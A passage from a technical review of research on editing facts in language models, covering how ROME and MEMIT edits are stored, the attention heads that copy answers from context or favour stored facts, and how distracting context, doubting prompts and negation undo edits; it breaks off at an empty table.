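In GPT-2 XL, the largest term closely matched the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Dropping that term restored the model's original output for 87% of 310 edits, and dropping the first 11 restored it for 94.5%. Neither step required training or information about which fact had changed. The edit stood out less in newer models. The similarity was 0.20 in Llama-3-8B, where Youssef and colleagues had to drop about 15 terms to restore 80% of the original outputs. In Qwen2.5 7B, they restored at most 63%.

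These results support the view that a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL works mostly because of its size. They don't rule out changes in attention, because a large vector at the subject can also attract attention. Size alone is a less complete explanation in newer models, where the edit is harder to separate from the rest of the matrix.

### Whether the original fact is erased

Holmov et al. and Youssef et al. both recovered original answers from edited weights. This is expected for ROME because the edit only adds a term to the old matrix, so a method that removes most of that term should restore most of the original answers.

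An edited model may be unable to use the old fact even if someone with access to the weights could restore it. At the edit's own key, the layer returns none of its old output, so the model might have no way to recall Paris from that layer on ordinary prompts. The word "suppressed" suits a fact that the model still retrieves somewhere but that loses to a stronger signal, rather than one that the edited layer no longer retrieves but an experimenter can recover by changing the weights.

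Both situations probably occur in the same model, because ROME leaves any other sources of the fact, in other MLPs and in attention heads, unchanged. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) provides stronger evidence that the original fact remains usable. It documents cases in which changing the prompt is enough to make a model return to the original answer with the edit still in place, and late attention heads help to restore that answer.

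Holmov and colleagues also use suppression to explain why edits fail to spread to related facts. They argue that if an edit only hides the original fact, nothing connected to that fact has changed. But completely erasing the fact at "Tower" would have much the same result, because a question that doesn't name the tower may have too little key overlap to trigger the edit. *CaKE* (2025), which studies multi-step reasoning, likewise treats an edit as taking effect only when the question activates the changed parameters.

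Edits showed little resistance to a contradicting context on the doubting prompts. When the prompt asserted the original answer, ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL survived only 7% of the time, although Holmov and colleagues found the edited layer's signal in this model to be 35 times as strong as before. More resistance might be expected if edits work mainly by drawing attention to the subject, because attention to "Tower" is not available for "Madrid". Either the extra attention to the subject is small on these prompts, or other heads bring in enough from the context to outweigh it.

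## Attention heads that copy from context and heads that favour stored facts

Several research groups have tried to identify the attention heads that copy an answer from the context and the heads that counteract them. They used unedited models, so the stored answer is one the model learned in training, such as Paris for the location of the Eiffel Tower. Their prompts usually state a false answer, such as Madrid, and then ask the question.

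### A head's direct effect on the score gap

One can compute a single head's direct effect, as McGrath and colleagues did for whole layers, by passing its output through the output matrix and reading off how many points it adds to each answer. The head's direct effect on the gap between the context answer $c$ and the stored answer $o$ is

$$g = w_c \cdot h_N - w_o \cdot h_N$$

Here $h_N$ is what the head adds at the final token, and $w_c$ and $w_o$ are the parts of the output matrix that score the two answers. The head favours the context answer when $g$ is positive and the stored one when $g$ is negative. If the prompt states the true answer, $c$ and $o$ are the same word and $g$ is zero for every head, so these experiments need false statements.

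The gap doesn't show which of the two scores a head has changed. A head that raises Paris's score by 4 points and Madrid's by 1 has a direct effect of −3, and so does a head that lowers Madrid's score by 3 and leaves Paris's unchanged. Both heads favour the stored answer, Paris, but only the first could be recalling it.

### Changing the answer by scaling one head

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used direct effects to look for single heads that could control the answer. Each prompt stated a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the country's capital. Pairing each country with every other country's capital produced 62,992 prompts. Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 384 heads, gave the context answer to 26% of them and the stored answer to 43%. It gave the stored answer more often when the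 country was common in its training text, and also when the false city was common there.

Yu and colleagues computed direct effects on 200 of these prompts and picked out heads that consistently pushed towards one answer. They then multiplied each candidate head's value vectors by a factor $\alpha$. A factor of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the head's output, and a negative factor reverses it. Head 7 in layer 15, which normally favours the stored capital, was the most effective. With its $\alpha$ set to $-0.7$, the model gave the context answer 86.2% of the time on the full set (88% in the abstract) and the stored answer 4% of the time. The effect of word frequency also disappeared.

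A negative factor reverses the head's effect rather than just switching it off. If the head normally favours Warsaw over London by 3 points, a factor of −0.7 makes it favour London by 2.1 points, a swing of 5.1 points. The experiment therefore shows that this head can control the answer, but not that it normally does. When Yu and colleagues amplified the same head instead, the effect was much smaller, with stored answers rising only from 43% to about 50%.

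Reversing the head also increased the number of answers that began "The capital of [country] is" from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of those 57,440 gave the context answer. Once the model has begun to repeat the false sentence, an induction head can finish it, so some of the effect may come from the new opening rather than weaker recall.

The head also seems to specialize in geography. Its value and output matrices mostly promote place names. When Yu and colleagues applied the same scaling to CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact, the model gave both stored and context answers less often. With a different sample of prompts, they found another head, in layer 11, that had a similar effect on capitals but promoted no obvious category of words.

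### Heads that lower the context answer

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tested a wider range of facts. They built 10,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 small (144 heads) and Pythia-6.9B. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small favoured the context answer, Google in this example, on 96% of its prompts.

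A few heads in layers 7 to 10 did most to favour the context answer. Two others, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10) and L11H10, supplied about 70% of the total direct effect favouring the stored answer. These two attended mainly to "Google", as the heads favouring the context answer did, rather than to the second "iPhone", from which they might be expected to read "Apple". They lowered the score of "Google" and did little to raise the score of "Apple".

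In copy suppression, a head attends to a word in the prompt and makes the model less likely to repeat it. Ortu and colleagues note that McDougall and colleagues had already found this behaviour in the same two heads. Removing both heads lowered the share of answers that matched the stored fact from 4.13% to 0.65%.

Ortu and colleagues then strengthened the suppression in each of the two heads by multiplying the attention weight from the final token to the context answer by 5. They did this after the softmax, so no other weight changed. Stored answers rose from 4% to 50%, although the change affected only two of the roughly 33,000 attention weights the model computes for a prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised stored answers from 30% to 50%.

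### Memory heads, context heads and pruning

Yu and colleagues had called their two kinds of head "memory heads" and "in-context heads". Jin and colleagues used similar labels for heads that contribute to the stored answer or to the one in the context. They ranked heads by path patching, which measures how a head's output affects the model's answer while other heads stay fixed. To score a context head, they first recorded every head's output on a prompt with a false capital, then ran the model again with a placeholder in place of the capital. They then repeated the original run, replacing one head's output with its output from the placeholder run and holding every other head at its recorded output. The more this reduced the model's preference for the false capital, the higher the head's score.

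They then pruned the heads that opposed the answer they wanted by setting those heads' outputs to zero. On questions about capitals, pruning context heads raised the average share of stored answers across eight models (1.3 to 13 billion parameters) from 49.7% to 93.7%. Pruning memory heads raised the average share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Instructions in the prompt were less reliable. Telling GPT-2 XL to answer from memory lowered its share of stored answers from 59.2% to 12.5%.

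Jin and colleagues chose the heads using only questions about capital cities, but pruning them also had the intended effect on other relations. In Llama-2 7B, the share of stored answers to questions about continents rose from 30.9% to 90.5%. They concluded that they had found universal memory and context heads, and suggested that the two roles may be mutually exclusive. The gains were uneven. In GPT-2 XL, the share of stored answers rose only from 37.2% to 50.9% on questions about the country of a person or place. It rose from 42.2% to 74.4% on questions about official languages, but about 16% of the answers after pruning matched neither the stored fact nor the context.

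### Do "factual" heads recall facts?

Two groups at the University of Amsterdam repeated Ortu and colleagues' experiments in 2025 and reproduced the main effect. They then asked whether L10H7 and L11H10 help the model recall facts or merely stop it from copying.

The heads suppress copying whether or not the copied statement is true. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the false statement in each prompt with a true one, and strengthening the heads still made the models less accurate. With the two attention weights multiplied by 5, GPT-2 small gave the true answer less than 90% of the time, and with a factor of 10, less than 70%. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% with a factor of 10, and its wrong answers were mostly words such as "the" or "also".

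Hints in the prompts explain much of the apparent recall. In 62% of the prompts for GPT-2 small, the subject's name contained the true answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". With a factor of 10, the model gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but to only 23% of the others, where 45% of its answers were neither true nor the one in the context. So once the heads had suppressed the false company, the model may often have copied the right one from the product's name. Pythia-6.9B depended less on such hints. Without them, the change in attention still raised its true answers from about 30% to about 40%.

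*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) found another problem with the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts stored in the model, but GPT-2 small correctly completed just 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts without the false statement. On Dotsinski and colleagues' new set of 6,098 stored facts, the original intervention still raised the share of stored answers from 5% to 46%, so facts missing from the model had not produced the effect.

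They also rewrote the second sentence as a question, so that the model could no longer answer by completing a repeated sentence. This alone raised the share of stored answers in GPT-2 small to 49.8%, about as much as changing the attention weights had done. They then applied the attention change to the question prompts as well:

| GPT-2 small, 4,329 question prompts | Stored answer | Context answer | Neither |
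|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified attention | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Two attention weights multiplied by 5 | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

The change removed nearly 2,000 context answers but added only about 600 stored ones. Most of the rest became some other word, as one would expect if the heads suppress an answer without supplying another.

Changing a few heads also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Dotsinski and colleagues switched off the head that most favoured the context answer and, separately, strengthened the two that most favoured the stored answer. These interventions raised the share of stored answers only from 15% to 22%. The choice between answers may depend on more heads in Llama, or measuring each head's direct effect on the output may fail to identify the heads that matter.

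Some heads favour different answers for different kinds of fact. Campregher and colleagues found that L24H5 in Pythia-6.9B favoured the context answer when the answer was a place and the stored answer when it was a language. Its average direct effect over all prompts was only 0.03, so the average alone would make the head look unimportant.

### One false sentence or a whole passage

The form of the context can reverse a head's role even when the claim stays the same. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li and colleagues compared prompts that stated a false capital in one sentence with prompts that elaborated it in a fluent passage, such as one that called Beijing the capital of France and praised its culture and landmarks. They worked mainly with Gemma-2b, an open model from Google, and removed its heads one at a time. The table covers the four heads whose removal most raised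 the probability of the context answer when the prompt contained a single false sentence. It gives the change in each answer's probability in percentage points.

| Head removed | Context answer, one false sentence | Context answer, coherent passage | Stored answer, one false sentence | Stored answer, coherent passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +18 | +4 | −3 | −3 |
| L15H6 | +16 | +8 | −4 | −4 |
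| L9H3 | +13 | −17 | −8 | +9 |
| L13H5 | +11 | −13 | −3 | +7 |

Removing either of the last two of the four heads made the context answer more likely after a single sentence but less likely after a passage. The paper calls all four "context heads", which is confusing because the context answer became more likely without them in the single-sentence prompts, so they must have been making it less likely there.

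Whole attention blocks and MLPs behaved similarly. Removing almost any of them made the stored answer less likely when the prompt contained no false statement, and more likely when it contained a false passage. Removing the output of a block or MLP made the stored answer more likely under all three conditions for only six attention blocks and one MLP.

Li and colleagues also found that changes that help separately can cancel when combined. They ranked heads by how much removing each one raised the stored answer's probability after a false passage, then removed several together. The probability was 0.03 in the intact model, 0.12 without the top head and 0.24 without the top three, but fell back to 0.14 without the top ten. They attribute this to the fact that removing a head in an early layer changes the input to later heads. A later head that was copying Beijing may then stop doing so, or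 even start to raise the probability of Paris, so removing it no longer has the effect it had when removed alone.

### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues designed JuICE ("Just Run Twice") to address this problem. It first scales one head at a time on four examples that cover the different kinds of context. From the heads whose scaling doesn't hurt the desired answer in any of these contexts, it selects the five with the largest total benefit (ten in larger models). It does this once for heads to strengthen and once for heads to weaken. For each new prompt, the method first runs the model unmodified and saves the selected heads' outputs. On the second run, it adds scaled copies of those outputs, with a negative scale for the heads to weaken.

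A small theoretical model shows why the saved outputs help. It has two layers with one head in each. The lower head is a previous-token head, and the upper head can both copy and recall. It attends to the context answer with a score of $a_c$ and to the subject with a score of $a_o$, before the softmax. For each unit of attention, it adds $u_c$ points to the context answer or $u_o$ points to the stored one. The context answer wins when

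$$e^{a_c}\,u_c > e^{a_o}\,u_o$$

When the model favours the answer from the context, the lower and upper heads both look like context heads, because copying depends on both. If a researcher removes the lower head, the upper head can no longer locate the token to copy, so it attends to the subject instead and starts to retrieve the stored fact. Removing both heads would therefore remove the stored answer as well.

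Suppose the upper head adds 5 points to Beijing on the first run. On the second run, with the lower head's output cancelled, it adds 3 points to Paris. Subtracting the upper head's saved output from the first run takes 5 points from Beijing and leaves the 3 points for Paris, so Paris leads by 8. Deleting the upper head would have left the two answers level.

In tests on six relations, Gemma-2b almost never gave the true answer after a false passage (0.2%). Jin and colleagues' pruning raised this to 42.4%, a single-run version of JuICE to 52.7%, and full JuICE to 73.4%. In Llama-2 7B, JuICE scored much higher than pruning after false passages (83.0% compared with 54.5%), but the two were almost equal after single false sentences (82.5% and 82.0%). Pruning also damaged ordinary recall in Gemma-2b. Without any false statement in the context, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 61.2% with pruning but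 was 79.1% with JuICE.

JuICE selected its heads using questions about capitals, but the same heads also worked for questions about athletes, authors and companies. So although many heads change role, some have a consistent enough effect to be useful across relations and kinds of context.

### How much the wording matters

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated Yu and colleagues' behavioural tests on 31 open models from four families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They measured the models' answers and used the logit lens, but didn't intervene on attention heads.

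In their experiments, the prompt's wording strongly affected whether Qwen3-14B gave the stored answer after a false statement about a country's capital. It did so 0.0% of the time when the prompt asked for the capital in a question-and-answer format, and 95.0% of the time when the same false statement was followed by "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. A researcher who ranked heads using only one of these formats would see the model either always copy from context or nearly always recall the stored fact.

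Replacing the single false sentence with a coherent passage raised the share of context answers in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. Text unrelated to the question had less predictable effects. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens on plant biology between the false statement and the question, the share of context answers rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but fell by 38.8 points in one 3-billion-parameter Ministral model.

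When the biology text came first, so that the false statement came immediately before the question, Pythia-2.8B gave the context answer only 40.7% of the time. An induction head that simply favours recent matches should have made copying more likely, so something else must be involved. Repeating the false statement had a more consistent effect, at least in the Pythia models, where stating it twice raised the share of context answers to between 85% and 97%.

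Larger models tended to give more stored answers, although the strength of this trend varied by family. Small models can have low rates because they don't know the fact. Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name any author in the books test, even without a false statement. Yu and colleagues found an effect of a country's frequency in every model they tested, but the two largest Qwen3 models didn't show it.

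Under the logit lens, a clear preference for one answer appeared only in the second half of each network. This is consistent with the late layers determining the answer, but it can't show whether different wordings change how strongly the same heads act or bring in different heads.

### What training for context use changes

The prompt can easily change a head's role. Gupta and Gupta (2026) examined whether further training can too, in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an instruction-tuned model with 336 heads, using nine recipes. Five used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers. Three used supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and one used DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

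Each copy of the model was tested on 1,089 CounterFact questions that the starting model could answer from memory, with a false answer in the context. Among responses that gave either the remembered answer or the false one, the starting model chose the false one 55.8% of the time. Fine-tuning on conflicting examples raised this to 62.0% and DPO raised it to 64.6%, while GRPO had little effect. On a test that matched DPO's training data, DPO raised the rate from 58.6% to 96.4%.

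Gupta and Gupta removed attention heads one at a time to find the eight that mattered most when the context and the stored fact disagreed. They did this separately for the starting model and for models trained with six of the recipes. Each trained model shared seven or eight of its top eight heads with the starting model. The top heads for a matched recall task with no conflicting context included none of these.

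Removing the eight conflict heads together reversed the model's preference on 84% of conflict prompts but on fewer than 1% of recall prompts. Removing the top recall heads was less selective, cutting the score difference by 6.79 on recall prompts and by 1.90 on conflict prompts. Some of the heads that recall a fact therefore also affect the output when the context contradicts that fact.

The trained models also relied on a direction in the residual stream that Gupta and Gupta had found before training. To compute it, they took the average final-token vector when the starting model followed the context and subtracted the average when it followed memory. When they subtracted this direction from the DPO model's vectors, the model gave the context answer 42.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% when they subtracted a random direction of the same length. Subtracting the direction also produced more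 responses that gave neither answer clearly. Adding it to the starting model reproduced 35% of DPO's gain at the largest strength that passed their checks for side effects.

Training for context use therefore mostly strengthened parts of the model that already used context. This is consistent with the role reversals Li and colleagues found by changing only the prompt, because Gupta and Gupta changed the weights and kept the type of prompt fixed. Gupta and Gupta's result gives some reason to expect that an edit, which changes far fewer weights, would leave the copying heads in place. But training on many examples of context use is very different from writing one strong association at "Tower".

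### A definition tied to a test

The same head can be a context head for one kind of prompt and a memory head for another. All these results fit a definition in which a head is a context head, for a given model and kind of prompt, if removing it lowers the context answer's score relative to the stored answer's, and a memory head if removing it raises that relative score. By this definition, all four Gemma heads in the table are memory heads when the prompt contains a single false sentence, but two of them are context heads when it contains a passage.

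The definition uses removal because a head can be necessary for copying without contributing directly to the answer. For example, the previous-token head in the theoretical model could have no direct effect on the context answer, yet copying stops without it. Removal can understate a head's importance when later layers compensate, so it helps to measure the direct effect as well.

"Kind of prompt" has to include the relation and the form of the context, or the effects of a head like L24H5 will cancel out when averaged. It also helps to report the scores for the context answer and the stored answer separately. L10H7 counts as a memory head in Ortu and colleagues' prompts, but the separate scores show that it suppresses copying and recalls little or nothing.

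### What must hold for an edited fact

After an edit, three answers may compete instead of two: Madrid from the prompt, Rome from the edit and Paris from whatever remains of the original association. One can't infer a head's effect on the gap between Madrid and Rome from its effect on the gap between Madrid and Paris, so one has to measure each pair.

The findings on memory heads transfer to edited facts only if the heads that carried "Paris" from "Tower" also carry "Rome". This is plausible, because the edit doesn't change those heads' weights, and in Yao and colleagues' example a head that had extracted an old attribute delivered the edited answer instead. But gradient descent optimised the edit's vector through all the layers above it, so the edited answer could depend on heads that played little part in recalling Paris. If so, pruning the old memory heads would not remove the edited answer.

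The balance between the two routes must also stay roughly the same, which is doubtful because an edited answer is often far more probable than a learned one when the question is asked without added context. In the inequality from the theoretical model, let $o$ now stand for the edited answer. Tripling $u_o$, the number of points the head adds when it reads the subject, has the same effect as raising the attention score $a_o$ by about 1.1, because $e^{1.1} \approx 3$. Either change could let the edited answer, Rome, outscore a Madrid copied from context that would have outscored the original answer, Paris, even if the copying heads are unchanged. Training frequency would also be a poor predictor of the outcome, since the edited association never appeared in the training text.

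However, when a prompt asserted the original answer, GPT-2 XL mostly gave that answer instead of the one ROME had edited in. An edit's strength on the question alone is therefore not enough to predict whether it will hold when context is added, because context can change both the signal at "Tower" and how much attention that signal receives.

Copy suppression probably carries over most easily, because it acts on words in the prompt rather than on the stored fact. A head like L10H7 would favour "Rome" by lowering the logit of a contradicting "Madrid" or "Paris" in the prompt, but it would also lower the logit of "Rome" if the prompt repeated the edited fact. Strengthening such heads would protect an edit in some prompts and weaken it in others.

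One could test this by choosing context and memory heads in an unedited model, making a single edit that changes the stored answer from Paris to Rome, and scaling the same heads on the same prompts. The context should give Madrid as the answer, not Paris, so that copying from context and recalling the original fact favour different words. If the heads control the choice between Madrid and Rome as they controlled the choice between Madrid and Paris before the edit, their roles have transferred.

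## When text before the question defeats an edit

An edit that works on "The Eiffel Tower is in" can fail when other text comes first. Several groups have measured how often this happens, mostly in open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. Their tests add very different kinds of text, and dropping the edited answer is a mistake in only some of them.

### Five kinds of context

The table assumes an edit that moved the tower from Paris to Rome.

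| What the context does | Example | Which answers count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts the original answer | "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | Depends on whether the model should trust the context |
| Mentions the original answer | "Paris hosted the Olympics in 2024." | Anything but Rome |
| Contains only a related word | "The Seine was high that winter." | Anything but Rome |
| Asserts a third answer | "The Eiffel Tower is in Madrid." | Paris always; Madrid depends on whether the model should trust the context |
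| Asserts the edited answer | "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome." | Anything but Rome |

A context that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris or Madrid contradicts the edit. One that only mentions Paris or the Seine is a distraction, because it gives no location for the tower and so no reason to answer anything other than Rome.

When the context contradicts an edit, the right answer depends on which source is more reliable. Suppose a company edits a model to record its new chief executive. The model should follow the edit if the prompt contains an old press release naming the previous one, but follow the prompt if it contains news that the new one has since resigned. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* makes the same distinction for unedited models, which should rely on memory when the context may mislead and on the context when their memory may be out of date.

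Retrieval researchers usually expect a model to follow the passage, and *FaithfulRAG* (2025) treats answers that ignore it as unfaithful. Editing benchmarks usually count every loss of the edited answer as a failure instead. Most of their edits replace a true fact with a false one, so a model that returns to the original answer fails the test even though that answer is true.

### CHED: sentences chosen to distract

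Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, built a benchmark called CHED (Contextual Hop Editing Dataset) from the facts in CounterFact. For each fact, they used Wikidata, a public database, to make separate lists of everything linked directly to the subject, the original answer and the edited answer. From each list they picked the ten words rarest across the dataset, then kept the five closest in meaning to that subject or answer. GPT-4o mini wrote a sentence of at most 20 words around each of these words. The sentence had to lead naturally into the question without naming the subject or either answer.

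One edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. The sentence paired with it says that FIBA regulates international competitions. "FIBA", the name of basketball's international federation, is linked to the original answer. CHED contains about 314,000 sentences that use linked words like this, and another 327,000 that directly name the subject, the original answer or the edited answer.

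Under Park and colleagues' strict rule, an edit succeeds only if the model's output of up to 50 tokens includes the edited answer and omits the original one. This catches models that start with the new answer and then return to the original. One edited model wrote that people in Colombia understand English, then added that the official language is Spanish. But the rule would also reject "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a two-hour flight from Paris", which is consistent with the edit.

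The table shows the success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before editing and after 1,000 edits with MEMIT or with CoRE, Park and colleagues' own method.

| Sentence before the question | Unedited | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Names the subject | 1.1% | 86.4% | 89.0% |
| Names the original answer | 0.4% | 46.4% | 55.4% |
| Names the edited answer | 40.1% | 93.6% | 95.1% |
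| Contains a word linked to the subject | 0.9% | 82.2% | 89.0% |
| Contains a word linked to the original answer | 0.9% | 72.7% | 83.1% |
| Contains a word linked to the edited answer | 13.0% | 88.0% | 93.2% |

Naming the original answer before the question cut MEMIT's success rate roughly in half. But some of the sentences that name it come close to asserting the original fact, such as "He started playing basketball in high school" before a question about Jordan's sport. The 46.4% figure therefore covers both mentions and near-assertions, and copying from that text could explain some of the failures.

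The 72.7% is harder to explain by copying, because a sentence about FIBA normally doesn't contain the word "basketball". If the model then calls Jordan a basketball player, the answer must have come mainly from its weights. But the success rate doesn't distinguish these cases from ones where the model gave some other wrong answer.

When the sentence named the edited answer, the unedited model gave that answer 40.1% of the time. Some of MEMIT's 93.6% in that row could therefore come from the context rather than the edit.

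Park and colleagues tried MEMIT on different sets of layers in Llama 3 and chose to edit only one layer, so their Llama 3 result can't show whether spreading an edit over several layers protects it. In GPT-J they edited three layers, and a word linked to the original answer still lowered the edit's success rate from 92.8% to 69.3%.

### Is it the related word, or any text at all?

Any sentence in front of the question might disturb an edit. To check this, Park and colleagues replaced the linked word with a random one and, separately, used random sentences. They ran each version both as plain text and in a chat format, with the sentence in the user's turn. The success rule was the same, but it covered only the first 10 tokens. These are the results for MEMIT in Llama 3:

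| Sentence before the question | Plain text | User's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a word linked to the original answer | 86.5% | 73.9% |
| Contains a random word instead | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Random sentence | 92.4% | 87.4% |

Park and colleagues conclude that the choice of word matters more than the rest of the sentence, which holds in the user's turn but not in plain text. In the user's turn, the linked word lowered the score by 11.3 percentage points more than a random word did. In plain text, the difference was only 1.7 points, smaller than the difference between the random word and the random sentence.

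Success in plain text was 86.5% over 10 tokens and 72.7% over 50. If both tests used the same edits, then in many of the longer test's failures the model gave the edited answer first and brought up the original later.

A word can distract the model even when it isn't part of a claim. When Park and colleagues put only the linked word before the question, edit success was 73.2%, almost the same as with a full sentence. But the word had to be distinctive. Sentences built around common words linked to the original answer lowered success only from 90.9% to 88.0%.

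Park and colleagues suggest that edits succeed less often when the preceding text is in the user's turn because training teaches models to pay close attention to what users write. But their comparison changes the format as well as the speaker, and even random sentences lowered success by 5 points more in the chat format. Putting the same sentence in an earlier assistant turn would separate the two effects.

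### Attention to the distracting word

Park and colleagues also measured how often the final token attended more to the linked word than to any other word in the context, averaging over every layer and head. Chance would give about 21%. For words linked to the original answer, the rate was 61.8% in unedited Llama 3, 59.1% after MEMIT and 57.8% after CoRE. They offer the lower rate after CoRE as an explanation for the method's robustness.

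CoRE and MEMIT differ by only 1.3 points in how often the linked word drew the most attention, which seems too small to explain a difference of 10.4 points in success. The relationship is clearer across MEMIT and four of its successors in Llama 3. Without exception, the more often the linked word drew the most attention, the less often the edits worked with that word in the context. However, the five methods rank in the same order when there is no context, so the strength of the edits could explain both patterns. GPT-J doesn't show this relationship between attention and success.

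Averaging over all heads also hides how each head uses the word. A head that attends to "FIBA" but adds nothing to the score of "basketball" counts as much as one that raises that score. The measure also compares only words within the context, so it can't show whether attention moved away from the subject.

### How CoRE makes edits less sensitive to context

One of CoRE's two changes to MEMIT is to replace the random openings, which usually have nothing to do with the fact, with 15 openings for each edit: five built around the subject, five around the original answer and five around the edited answer.

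It also adds a penalty to the search for the new value vector. Park and colleagues had found that MEMIT edits made the model's later layers differ more from one context to another than they did before editing. The penalty discourages this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\left\|h_i^{\ell}-h_j^{\ell}\right\|^2$$

Here $h_i^\ell$ is the hidden vector at layer $\ell$ when opening $i$ comes first, $D$ is its dimension, $L$ is the number of layers covered and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For $N$ openings, the inner sum equals $N$ times the sum of squared distances from the average vector, so the penalty measures variance. In Llama 3, the penalty covers all 28 layers above the edited one.

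When the context included a word linked to the original answer, the new openings alone raised success from 72.7% to 80.1%, and adding the penalty raised it to 83.1%. When the sentence named the original answer, the openings raised success from 46.4% to 49.8%, and adding the penalty raised it to 55.4%, still 37 points lower than CoRE's success without context.

CoRE did about as much damage to the rest of the model as MEMIT. The average score on five general tests was 49.9 before editing, 47.1 after MEMIT and 47.6 after CoRE. Success on facts about other subjects, which should have stayed the same, fell from 48.1% to about 35% with both methods. CoRE's penalty weight $\lambda$ also needs tuning for each model, with values from 0.0002 to 0.1, and stronger penalties tended to lower success without context.

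A high score on CHED doesn't always mean that a model has learned the fact well. EMMET, another successor to MEMIT, kept 90.5% of its edits in Llama 3 when the sentence contained a word linked to the original answer, but it reduced the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 66.9 to 15.1. A model can also score higher on CHED by ignoring a context that should change its answer. An editor trained to reduce the influence of context could therefore score well while making the model worse at reading a correct passage.

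### Doubting prompts and related passages

Ma, Ju and colleagues ran an earlier set of tests in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024). They wrote the doubting prompts that Cao and colleagues later used to compare ROME and MEMIT with steering methods, and that *SAKE* (2025) reused.

The prompt that only denies the edited answer suggests no alternative, so a model that changes its answer may simply be complying with the user. The prompt that asserts the original answer gives the model that answer to copy, and it also includes a line in which the model appears to agree, though the model did not write it.

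Ma and colleagues report combined results for the two prompts. In Llama-2-7B-chat, ROME's edits survived 16.9% of the time, and the original answer appeared 40.7% of the time. For MEMIT, the figures were 24.2% and 33.9%. Edits made by fine-tuning one later layer survived only 7.1% of the time, so ROME and MEMIT are not the only methods vulnerable to doubt.

In another test, Ma and colleagues placed about 300 words from the subject's Wikipedia page before the question, with the original answer removed. ROME's success fell from 99.9% to 55.7%, and the model still gave the original answer 26.3% of the time. MEMIT did better, with 81.2% success and the original answer appearing 14.5% of the time. In Yan and colleagues' test, long unrelated text did far less damage to ROME edits. The two groups used different prompts and defined success differently, but the gap suggests that related content does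 more harm than length alone.

Replacing the subject's name in the question with a pronoun cut success further, to 21.3% for ROME and 39.6% for MEMIT. This fits how both methods store an edit, because the key that triggers it comes from the subject's name, which only the passage can now supply.

These tests may understate how often original answers return, because a model can't return to an answer it couldn't produce before the edit. Unedited Llama-2-7B-chat produced the original answer to only 57.0% of the CounterFact questions when given worked examples of the kind of answer wanted. But related passages did less harm when the edits reflected real changes in the world. In GPT-J, ROME's success rate on such edits was 84.4% after a related passage, though still only 46.3% after prompts expressing doubt.

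Ma and colleagues also had GPT-4 play a user who chatted with Llama-2-7B-chat, for up to five turns, about 50 facts that MEMIT had successfully edited. In 38% of the conversations the model returned to the original answer, and in another 22% it dropped the edited answer without settling on the original one. GPT-4 was instructed not to suggest an answer along the way, but it was allowed to ask a closing question that named both.

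Using more varied contexts during editing raised ROME's success rate on questions that followed related passages from 55.6% to 71.8%, an early sign that CoRE's approach could work. But on prompts that expressed doubt, success fell from 16.9% to 13.5%. Separating the question from the surrounding text before the model answered raised success on these prompts to 75.5%, though this step could also remove valid corrections along with mistaken objections.

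### Third answers and retrieved passages

Few researchers have tested edited models with a context like the one about Madrid, which contradicts both the original and the edited answer. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) reports such a test on models changed by several recent editors. The context easily overrode the edit, and the models' preference for the edited answer fell significantly. If the context was trustworthy, the models were right to follow it. Either way, the edits didn't stop the models from responding to a new claim.

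The paper also found that editing made models more sensitive to contexts that supported either the original or the edited answer, even when the edit had failed. It suggests that the editors mostly weaken a model's tendency to give the original answer rather than precisely replacing that answer. If so, a sentence that supports the edited answer may make a weak edit look stronger than it is.

*From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) tests edits with a prompt that mentions both the original and edited answers and has the model write about the subject before choosing between them. Some edits that survive direct questions fail this test. The model's own text about the subject becomes context for its final answer, so that text could lead it back to the original fact without help from the user.

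Retrieval would be the most practical setting for such tests, because a system could fetch an outdated page about an edited fact. Research on editing has mostly used retrieval for other purposes. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) fetches the edited fact and puts it in the prompt, so the passage supports the edit. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tests edited models against external documents, but on unedited facts. The effect of a contradictory retrieved passage on a ROME or MEMIT edit remains largely untested.

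### When the question itself contains "not"

Text inside the question can also expose a weak edit. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, then had them complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also asked the models whether it was true or false that her mother tongue is English. They tested nine editors, including MEMIT, with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. The table gives MEMIT's results in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

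| Dataset | Edited answer after "is" | Edited answer after "is not" | New statement judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
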